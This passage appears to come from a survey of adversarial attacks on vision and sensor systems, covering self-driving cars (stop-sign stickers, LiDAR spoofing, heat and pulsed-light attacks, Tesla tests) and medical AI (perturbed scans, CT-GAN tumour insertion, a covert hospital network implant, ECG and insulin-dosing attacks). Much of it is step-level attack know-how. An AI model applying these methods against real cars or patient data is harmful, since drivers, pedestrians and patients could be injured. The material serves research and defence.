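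The results refuted the claim that a change of angle destroys adversarial examples, but they were weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3 units from the turtle. By contrast, a sign becomes eight times as wide in the image as a car approaches it from 40 metres to 5 metres. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range.

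### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested real road signs over a much wider range of distances. They averaged the loss over simulated changes and over photographs of a sign taken from different positions, because simulation can miss physical effects. A mask confined the perturbation to a few patches that resembled graffiti. To place the mask, they first computed an attack over the whole sign that favoured changing few pixels, then looked at where the changes clustered. The objective also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

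The resulting black and white stickers made a classifier label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, which were 1.5 to 12 metres away at angles of up to 60 degrees. The researchers then drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 32 km/h, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Similar stickers worked against another classifier from 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

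Eykholt and colleagues had trained both classifiers themselves and knew their weights. They also cropped each frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the attack's success rate fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. The experiment showed that a perturbation can keep working during a real approach at low speed, but it did not test any car maker's system.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a practical objection. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes less skill than designing adversarial stickers. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good reason not to treat stop signs as the main danger, but it is a weaker objection to attacks that hide a pedestrian, because maps can't show where people will be standing.

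### Detectors are harder to fool

A classifier gives one label to a cropped picture, but a car needs a detector, which searches the whole scene and draws a box around each object. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the stop signs with stickers. Detectors place boxes imprecisely, so the sticker pattern reaches the final classification step at varying sizes and offsets, which may disrupt it.

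The sceptics themselves soon produced an attack that sometimes worked. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a stop sign over frames from several videos and printed three versions. Faster R-CNN detected the two milder ones about as often as a real sign nearby. It detected the third, which had an extreme pattern, in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the real sign. Detection depended heavily on the background. The detector almost always missed a bright print of this pattern in front of trees, but detected it in 22 of 24 frames at close range against the sky. Small stickers fooled the detector only occasionally.

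Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, made stickers work as well. YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss an object, has to suppress the stop sign in all 1,805 boxes. Their loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and the attack lowered it until it fell below the detection threshold. They also varied the size and position of the sign during the optimisation. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign, at distances of up to 9 metres:

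| Attack | Detector | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| The same poster, as a transfer attack | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

They left moving vehicles to later work. In a preliminary appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there, the detector reported stop signs when shown stickers that meant nothing to people.

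These attacks are easy to see. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, says that people would probably notice its altered signs but still read them correctly. The dispute ended with both sides partly right, because faint perturbations computed for one image rarely keep fooling a detector as the car moves, while conspicuous ones optimised over many views can.

### Patches and harmless-looking signs

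An adversarial patch can work without being on the object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used expectation over transformation to compute a small printed pattern that works in any scene. When they put one on a table, a classifier identified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. Anyone could download and print such a patch without knowing how to compute it. Later researchers made patches for people to wear or carry. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) credits Thys and colleagues with showing that one patch can hide a person from a detector.

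In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered company logos and advertisements so that their recognition system classified them as traffic signs. The system looked for circles in the video and passed each one to a classifier. The classifier gave an ordinary round logo low confidence and a label that changed from frame to frame, so the system could discard it. It gave each altered logo a consistent traffic-sign label with high confidence.

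In the road test, the researchers put printed signs 76 centimetres wide on a pole and drove towards them from about 24 metres away at 16 km/h. The system gave the attacker's chosen label in 95.74% of the detected frames for altered traffic signs and 95.24% for custom signs built from a blank disc, but only 56.60% for logos. The success rates above 95% reported in the abstract do not hold for logos on the road. The researchers again used their own classifier and tested only two signs of each type.

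*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, also used lenticular printing, in which ridged plastic shows different pictures from different angles. A driver can then see one sign while a camera mounted elsewhere on the car captures another.

### False and missing LiDAR points

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes. An object 10 metres away returns an echo after about 67 nanoseconds. An attacker can pick up the sensor's pulses with a light detector and fire a laser back after a chosen delay. The sensor records the false echo as a point on an object at the corresponding distance.

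In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues used this effect to design an appearing attack on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's neural network did not detect blindly injected points as an obstacle, so they searched for arrangements that it did detect, which raised the success rate to about 75%. In 2020 Jiachen Sun and colleagues reached about 80% on average against several networks without knowing their internals. They exploited the fact that a distant or half-hidden car returns only a few points. The networks classified an equally sparse cluster as a car even when it was close and unobstructed.

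Attackers can also make LiDAR points disappear. Many sensors keep only the strongest echo from each direction and discard anything that seems to be right in front of the lens. In 2023 Cao and colleagues fired pulses that were stronger than the real echoes and appeared to come from right in front of the lens. The sensor kept each false echo instead of the real one, then discarded it. In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to place false points precisely. Takami Sato and colleagues reported in 2024 that a rapid stream of laser pulses could still remove points from these sensors' data.

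An attacker can fool LiDAR without a laser by changing an object's shape. In 2021 Cao and colleagues altered the surfaces of everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, so that both the camera and LiDAR networks failed to detect them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and 3D-printed versions also worked. This undermines one reason car makers combine sensors, which is that one should detect what another misses.

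*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a cruder attack, by researchers in Munich, that requires access to the car. Special tape stuck over a LiDAR or camera shifts the sensor's apparent viewpoint.

### Heat against thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation and can pick out a warm pedestrian in the dark. As *Thermal Topology Collapse* points out, they do not record reflected visible light, so a printed pattern has little effect on them and an attacker needs something hot or cold. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), Zhu, Li and colleagues arranged small light bulbs on a board to hide the person holding it. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), such a board costs about $5 and reduced a detector's average precision by 34.5% in recorded video. Average precision is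 a score that counts both missed people and false alarms.

Researchers from Florida, Toyota and other institutions presented a different kind of attack at the NDSS security conference in 2026, using heat to disturb the processing inside the camera. One weak point is equalisation, which converts temperatures into brightness levels. If a camera spreads temperatures from 10 to 35 °C evenly over 255 brightness steps, a pedestrian at 30 °C differs from a background at 15 °C by 153 steps. If a heat source at 300 °C enters the picture and the camera stretches its range to include it, the difference shrinks to 13 steps, making the pedestrian almost invisible.

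Heat can also upset the calibration that evens out differences between pixels, which can create a false image of an obstacle. Reflections in the lens can create false objects too. Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, reports that some of these false images lasted for several minutes after the heat source was gone.

The researchers tested three commercial cameras. Average precision for pedestrians fell by about 50%, and by about 45% for networks that combine thermal and ordinary images. Parker adds that in some tests, at up to 40 km/h, the systems missed every pedestrian, and that attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. Both are the worst results from particular set-ups, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack would work on an ordinary road.

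### Projected and pulsed light

A projector can put an adversarial pattern on a stop sign and remove it seconds later, leaving no evidence. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) lists this technique as SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations). Giulio Lovisotto and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and reported success rates of up to 99% in dim conditions, but bright daylight overpowers the projection.

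Light can also interfere with how a camera builds its image. Many cameras read out a picture row by row, so a light that flickers during the readout adds stripes, which attackers have used to erase objects or imitate traffic signals. The newest attack of this type exploits high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. An HDR camera takes several exposures in quick succession, long ones for the dark parts of a scene and short ones for the bright parts, and merges them. Merging them correctly depends on the light staying the same throughout.

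In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violated this assumption with a flashlight that pulses 120 times a second, or once every 8.3 milliseconds. Some commercial sensors use exposures of about 50, 6.25 and 0.8 milliseconds. If the pulses are very short, the longest exposure records six of them and the shortest usually records none. The exposures then record inconsistent brightness levels for the same scene, and the merged picture can come out nearly black even though the attacker has added light.

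A 2-watt flashlight 2 metres away made 50.0% of an iPhone's frames and 33.7% of a Wyze security camera's frames at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same strength. Most of the other cameras' images became brighter or lost contrast in places. A camera running without HDR also had many darkened frames, but few were at least 80% darker, so HDR's merging of exposures explains only part of the effect.

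Domeke and colleagues also tried the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in a parked car with the flashlight 3 metres away. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames. The display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that had appeared without the pulses. The researchers could not tell which part of the software had failed.

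In simulation, the attack was strong only at night and weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance that a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds. A flashlight at the roadside would therefore have little time to work, but one mounted on the vehicle ahead could stay within range.

### What better training could fix

Stickers, patches, altered shapes, bulb boards and projected patterns are attacks on a learned model. The sensor records the scene correctly, but the network misinterprets the recording. The recording contains enough information for a better network to interpret it correctly, as a person looking at the same picture usually would, but present training methods are far from producing such a network.

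Some attacks exploit the physics or electronics of a sensor to remove LiDAR points, compress thermal contrast or blacken HDR frames, so the lost information never reaches the network. If an attacker removes every echo from a pedestrian, the remaining points may be the same as those from an empty road, and training cannot teach a network to distinguish identical inputs. At most, the network could learn to recognise abnormal inputs, such as a frame that suddenly goes dark, so that the car can slow down.

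Injecting false LiDAR points exploits both weaknesses, because the sensor registers false echoes as real and the network classifies a few false points as a car. Training could help the network reject clusters that are too sparse for their distance, but it could not help the network reject false points that match those from a real car.

Sensor weaknesses therefore need remedies in the sensor or in how the car compares data from several sensors. Adding a second sensor is not enough if the network gives both equal weight, as the 45% loss in the combined thermal and ordinary images shows. Domeke and colleagues tried a remedy in the image processing that compares the exposures and discards any that are inconsistent with the rest before merging. In a simulated night scene with three exposures, it found the corrupted one in all 756 cases and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. They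 have not tested it in a commercial camera, where the manufacturer controls the software that merges the exposures.

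## Attacks on medical images and body signals (2018 to 2026)

Attacking medical images avoids most of the difficulties of attacking a car. Hospitals take X-rays in standard positions with standard exposures and store them as files, so someone who can change the file doesn't need a perturbation that survives changing light or a moving camera. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues made this point in an early study of the threat, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and also argued that people inside the health system have a financial motive to use such attacks.

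### Eye, chest and skin classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues trained three networks on public data, each modelled on a well-known medical system. They trained the networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles, with one network for each task. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, with two possible outputs.

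The researchers used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, which produced changes people could not see. They also computed visible adversarial patches that work on any image. For the transfer attacks, they used a separately trained network of the same design. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the real images that the network most confidently assigned to the target class.

| Input | Eye | Chest | Skin |
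|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

These figures are accuracies, which can mislead when most of the images show no disease. The AUC is a better measure. It is the probability that the network scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The real-image patch barely changed the accuracy on chest X-rays, but it lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539.

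In the transfer tests, the attacker had the advantage of knowing the target network's design. Finlayson and colleagues consider this realistic because most medical image networks are adapted from a small set of ImageNet models and their developers usually publish the design.

### Who would gain from an attack

The argument about motive starts with billing. One study estimated that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Doctors and hospitals send insurers codes for each diagnosis and treatment, insurers use software to look for unjustified claims, and some providers choose their codes with that software in mind. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, gives an example from the Endocrine Society, whose website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with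 obesity because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It recommended billing for the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Each code is true, but the doctor has selected them to get the claim approved.

Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a network classifies it as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could add a small perturbation to the patient's photograph that changes the network's answer but leaves the patient identifiable. If the dermatologist sent in a photograph of another patient's melanoma instead, the insurer could detect the swap, because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, on which experts disagree anyway, a human reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

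A drug company might also alter scans if a regulator let software determine whether tumours had shrunk in a trial. An insurer might alter retinal photographs so that fewer patients qualified for surgery it had to cover. In all these cases the attacker is an authorised user who supplies the data and doesn't need to break into the model.

The billing evidence makes the motive believable, but the argument about images also depends on insurers or regulators letting a network decide payments or approvals. Finlayson acknowledged in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that this part was hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image networks for approvals. According to the *Science* article, no sophisticated attack had yet been found in health care.

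Dishonest users have easier options too. A dermatologist can photograph a mole several times and submit the most favourable picture, or change the camera angle. Finlayson expected doctors to be more comfortable with this than with submitting faked images. These methods are also easier to deny than computed noise, which leaves evidence in the file. The incentive argument is therefore stronger for billing codes and selective photography than for the invisible perturbations in the experiments.

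Finlayson thought that attacks meant to injure patients were unlikely. People had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and few had seemed motivated to do it.

### How small a change is enough

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) studied the same three tasks in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varying how much the attack could change each pixel. With a limit of one brightness step out of 255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on eye and chest images and 0.4% on skin images. They concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than natural ones, which they said often need changes of more than 8 brightness steps.

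That comparison is uneven because the figure for natural images comes from targeted attacks by Kurakin and colleagues, which had to produce one particular label out of many, while the medical attacks succeeded with any wrong answer. The chest network also performed poorly on unaltered images. Its accuracy was 94.0%, but its AUC was only 0.61, so most of the accuracy probably came from a large majority of healthy images.

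Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the vulnerability. Biological textures may draw the network's attention to areas unrelated to the disease, and networks designed for ImageNet may be too large for simpler medical tasks. To support the second explanation, they plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose much more steeply for medical images than for natural ones. Comparing small and large networks on the same medical task would test the explanation more directly. The explanation also has to account for Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks resist attacks better when they are larger.

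Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, tested cancer images. They trained one network on 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, one on 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms, and one on 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. Each network had to decide whether cancer was present, and the two classes were balanced. The table shows accuracy under PGD, with budgets as the paper gives them:

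| Images | Unaltered | Budget 0.002 | Budget 0.004 | Budget 0.002, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 25.6% | 67.7% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 63.4% |
| MRI | 86.1% | 24.3% | 6.4% | 87.2% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.004 is about one brightness step. The smaller budget lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, so the medical networks were more fragile in this test. This may be partly because the medical tasks were harder. A network that misclassifies a quarter of unaltered scans probably has many other scans close to its decision boundary, where a very small change is enough to alter the classification.

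Some of these budgets allow only changes too small to store in an ordinary picture file. A file with 8 bits per colour stores only whole brightness steps, so saving the image would round away any change of less than half a step. The attacker would need a finer format, such as the 16-bit one used for some mammograms, or access to the pixel values after the software has loaded the image.

### Are attacked scans easy to detect?

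Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could recognise the attacked images. One detector, kernel density, measures how close an image's logits are to those of training images from the same class. It reached an AUC of at least 0.99 against all four attacks on all three kinds of image. A classifier trained on the network's internal values reached an AUC of at least 0.98. On natural images, similar detectors often stayed below 0.80 against some attacks.

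Medical images may produce simple patterns inside a model, concentrated on the diseased area. The attacks disturbed regions far outside that area, so the altered patterns stood out.

However, none of the attacks tried to evade the detectors. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten detectors in 2017, including kernel density. The kernel density score depends on the logits, so the logit-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on a later detector should work against it too. The high detection rates are therefore evidence only about attackers who don't try to evade detection.

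*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that removes one of the clues that Ma and colleagues identified. The attack uses a separate network to outline the lesion, then changes only the pixels inside the outline. It is also designed to preserve the fine texture of the skin or retina. The paper reports that the altered images fool unknown models more often and are harder to notice than those of earlier attacks.

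Detectors sometimes miss adversarial images even when the attack isn't designed to evade them. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested several detectors on CT, mammography and MRI images. The detectors worked well overall but missed some altered images, and smaller perturbations were harder to detect. The study used one network design and only white-box attacks.

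### Tissue slides and blood smears

In pathology, the input is a digital slide of stained tissue, usually so large that software has to cut it into tiles. In 2022 Narmin Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Both had to identify subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer, and they were about equally accurate on unaltered slides. The convolutional networks were highly vulnerable to white-box and black-box attacks, while the transformers were far more robust. Adversarial training helped the convolutional networks, but it required knowing the type of attack in advance. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended transformers for pathology.

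A more recent experiment shows that choosing a transformer is not enough. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) examined networks for finding malaria parasites in blood cells with a portable microscope. To fit a small transformer on the device, they stored its numbers as 8-bit integers, a form of compression called quantisation. The compressed model was 97.9% accurate on unaltered images, 0.11 percentage points below the uncompressed version.

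The compressed transformer resisted the one-step FGSM attack, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The accuracy of a convolutional network designed for phones also fell to 0%. Quantisation rounds values inside the network, which is a known cause of obfuscated gradients, so resistance to FGSM was weak evidence of robustness. The transformer still had 81% accuracy against perturbations transferred from another network. Keeping the model secret would therefore give a clinic some protection against this attack, though perturbations from a better-matched substitute network might transfer more successfully.

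The two studies used different images, transformers and attacks, so they do not directly contradict each other. A transformer can need a larger perturbation to fool it than a convolutional network does, and still fail when the attacker uses enough steps and a large enough budget.

### Adding and removing tumours

An attacker can also change what a scan shows. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones.

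The data came from 1,284 women. The diagnostic network had an AUC of 0.82 and correctly classified 363 of 438 test images. Altering those 363 images changed the network's answer for 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer from an image changed the answer more often (42 of 44 images) than adding it (209 of 319).

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether mammograms were real or altered. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered ones, and more experienced readers did not consistently do better. After the specialists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, two improved at spotting alterations, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse. One of those who improved also began to distrust real images, and her accuracy on them fell from 65% to 49%.

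These readers were not making diagnoses. They saw images at reduced resolution without the patient's history or earlier scans, which might have exposed some of the changes.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, had already tested the effect of such changes on diagnosis, using three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs. Their program works as follows:

1. Choose a place in the lung to add a tumour, or find an existing one to remove.
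2. Cut out a small cube around it and scale it to 32 points on each side.
3. Blank out the central cube, 16 points on each side.
4. Have a generator fill the gap, using the surrounding tissue as a guide. One generator has learned from large nodules and adds tumours, and another has learned from tiny harmless ones and removes them.
5. Add noise like the scanner's and blend the cube back into the scan.

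Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Thirty scans had added tumours, 30 had tumours removed, and 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with tumours removed. These per-patient counts come from the paper's detailed results, and its summaries give somewhat higher rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. A prize-winning screening network found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

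The radiologists then learned about the attack and examined 20 more scans. Added tumours still deceived them 70% of the time and removals 90% of the time, according to the results section, though the introduction gives 60% and 87%. The radiologists also mistook some real tumours for fakes. Tumours pasted in from other scans, a cruder method, were much easier to catch. One radiologist identified all ten but also called three of ten real tumours fake.

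A more robust classifier would not solve this problem, because a network that reports a tumour in a scan convincingly altered to show one has interpreted the image correctly. The image no longer shows the patient's body, and the hospital can only find this out by checking where the file came from or by examining the patient again.

### Reaching the scans in a hospital

With a working hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get to its scan files. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors to the radiology department. They then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hand-sized computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the network that carries scans to the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds. They hid it under a floor panel and could control it by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

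Researchers scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and change the images. The scanner sent the data twice, once without encryption and once through a connection that was supposed to be encrypted but also carried readable data. Within ten minutes, the device they used to intercept the data had collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff.

The company that supplied the hospital's imaging software, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told the researchers that its customers did not usually encrypt this traffic. Other sites therefore probably had the same weakness in 2019. The team did not carry out the whole attack on a patient, from altered scan to wrong treatment, so the diagnostic trial and the hospital test have to be considered together.

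### When a clinician can catch the error

Attacks that add invisible noise to a medical image require different checks from attacks that change the anatomy it shows. Invisible noise leaves the tumour in a mammogram visible, so a radiologist who reads the image independently can see that the software is wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider such attacks relatively easy for a specialist to catch. If someone removes the tumour from the image, the radiologist sees healthy tissue and the software reports it, and their agreement makes the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

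A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's answer gives much better protection than one who reads only the scans the software flags. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration permitted the first system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. A wrong "healthy" result from such a system might go unnoticed until a later examination.

Asking clinicians to look for altered scans would work poorly if attacks were rare. After training, the best reader in the mammogram study correctly identified 70% of altered images and 95% of real ones. If one scan in every 10,000 were altered, a reader this accurate would wrongly flag about 500 real scans and have a 30% chance of missing the altered one.

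### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a series of voltages measured over time. PGD can change each voltage separately, which adds square steps that no heart produces. In 2020 Xintian Han and colleagues developed an attack on ECG classifiers that avoids these steps. The attack adjusts an underlying perturbation, blurs it with several bell-shaped curves of different widths, and adds the average of the results to the recording, so neighbouring values move together. If the underlying perturbation alternates between +0.02 and −0.02, the blurring cancels most of it, so the attack must use slower changes to fool the network.

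One attack targeted a network that sorted heart recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms, and noise. The attack changed the answer on about three-quarters of the recordings the network had classified correctly, and specialists could not reliably tell the altered recordings from real ones.

As with images, the attacker needs access to the data between the sensor and the classifier. The *Science* article suggests that one such attacker could be a company running a drug trial that compares readings from wearable devices before and after treatment.

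One proposed defence, *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024), trains several networks to rely on different features of the signal. A perturbation that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others, and disagreement among them can serve as a warning. This defence resembles the diverse ensemble for CIFAR-10 that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy, so it needs testing against attacks on all the networks at once.

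### From a wrong glucose value to a wrong dose

In automated insulin delivery, a false glucose reading can cause harm without anyone making a diagnosis. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts where the level is heading, and a pump adjusts the insulin. An attacker could change the readings on their way to the software, or make small changes to several recent readings that cause a large error in the prediction. In 2024 Mohammed Elnawawy and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a machine-learning glucose-monitoring system by inserting false data through a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between the meter and the app.

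A simplified dosing rule shows how the error spreads:

correction dose = (predicted glucose − target) / sensitivity,

where the sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin causes. Suppose a patient's glucose is steady at the target of 120 mg/dL and one unit lowers it by 50. The correct dose is zero. If an attack raises the prediction to 220, the rule gives (220 − 120)/50 = 2 units. That much insulin could lower the patient's glucose towards 20 mg/dL, far below the 54 at which doctors consider low glucose serious, and the patient could lose consciousness. A falsely low prediction would make the pump withhold insulin, which usually takes longer to become dangerous.

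Safety limits can interrupt this sequence. If the pump can give at most 0.5 units at a time, the dose triggered by the first false prediction lowers glucose by about 25 mg/dL. If the attack then stops, the software measures a level below target and gives no more insulin. If the attack continues, four doses add up to the same 2 units. Software that subtracts insulin still active in the body would stop there, but the patient would already have received the harmful amount. The dose limit therefore mainly gives the patient time to notice symptoms or check with a finger-prick test.

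Many pumps also stop delivering insulin when measured glucose is low. This helps when an attack affects only the prediction, because the sensor readings still show the true fall. If the attacker controls the readings, the safety rule and the dosing rule use the same false values, and an independent glucose measurement is more useful than a more robust prediction network.

### Research models and commercial products

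Almost all of this evidence comes from research models. Finlayson, Ma, Joel, Zhou, Hasan and their colleagues attacked networks they had trained themselves, and the screening network in the CT-GAN study came from a public competition. None of these experiments attacked a commercial diagnostic product cleared for use on patients.

Commercial products may well have the same weakness, since the research models use similar designs and training methods, and adversarial examples have appeared in nearly every kind of network tested. How often attacks would succeed against these products is much less certain. A product may resize or compress the image, combine several views, or reject low-quality scans, and any of these steps could disrupt a perturbation computed for the network alone. An attacker who knows the steps could include them in the calculation, as researchers have done when breaking other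 defences.

### Defences and their cost

In the study by Joel and colleagues, adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it helped less as the allowed perturbation grew. Under attack, the retrained networks were still 8 points less accurate on CT and 13 points less accurate on mammography than the ordinary networks were on unaltered images. In their review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) conclude that adversarial training rarely restores a cancer-imaging network's original performance.

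Guarantees by proof also remain partial, since HyCAS left more than a third of chest X-rays uncertified even for small changes.

A small loss of accuracy on unaltered images can matter in medicine. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes a defence that adds noise to the input. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.72% to 98.08%, and the paper concludes that the noise does not affect the network's ability to classify them. But the error rate rose by half, from 1.28% to 1.92%, which would mean 64 more errors in 10,000 examinations. To justify using the defence, a hospital would have to expect it to prevent more harm than those errors caused, which is hard to argue where attacks are rare and clinicians already review every image.

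Checking whether a file has changed does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues propose computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, when the device captures the image. Anyone can recompute the hash later, and if even one pixel has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. The hospital has to store the original hash where an attacker cannot replace it. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner add a digital signature, which others cannot forge without the scanner's secret key. The standard file format for medical images already supports signatures, but these researchers had not seen any hospital use them.

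Signatures would expose both invisible noise and added tumours if the viewing software checks them and the diagnostic network receives the signed file. They would not detect changes made before capture. If an ophthalmologist stuck an adversarial patch on the camera lens so that every patient appeared to have eye disease, a scenario Finlayson and colleagues describe, the camera would still sign the pictures as genuine.

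## Tests on production cars and complete driving systems (2019 to 2026)

Most experiments with stickers and patches ended when a network produced a wrong output for a video frame. In a car, other software may combine that output with earlier frames, a map or another sensor before the car brakes or steers. An attack succeeds at the model level if it makes the network's output wrong, and at the system level if it changes what the car does. From 2019, researchers tested attacks on production cars.

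### The first demonstrations

Researchers at the car-electronics company Harman made the first printed signs to fool a production car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used their own classifier to compute altered speed-limit signs, and kept the changes grey so that they looked like wear. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from many angles. About 100 fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the original sign. The team printed some of these and drove a car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

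Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign recognition, and did so on almost every lap. This figure includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues had discarded most of the computed signs before printing, so the figure does not measure how often a typical one would work. They do not name the car or its software version, and they report no response from its maker.

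Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described two ways to fool a Tesla's cameras. An image on a television in front of the windscreen turned on the automatic wipers, and stickers on the road made Autopilot, the driver-assistance system, steer into the oncoming lane. According to CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot*, the car was a Model S 75 and the road attack used three stickers. The lab's summary gives a software version, 2018.6.1, only for a separate hack that let the lab steer the car with a gamepad.

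Tesla replied that the lane test was not a real-world concern, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. It also said it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad hack before receiving the report. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the work, according to The Register (2019). Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown the lane attack in real driving conditions.

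In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported a simpler attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a Mobileye camera system with the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers started with four computed stickers on a 35 mph sign and removed them one by one. They found that a 2-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the "3" was enough to make the camera read 85. The cruise control then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed. The attack worked only if the driver had double-tapped the cruise control lever.

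McAfee had informed both companies more than four months earlier. Neither planned to fix the older system, but Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs. In a brief test, the tape did not fool a 2020 camera. Mobileye also argued that the tape could mislead a person, and that it had designed the system to assist a human driver (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). The tape crudely altered a digit, so its success is little evidence of whether computed perturbations transfer to production cars. It does show how a single misread sign could control a car's speed.

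### Phantoms on roads and billboards

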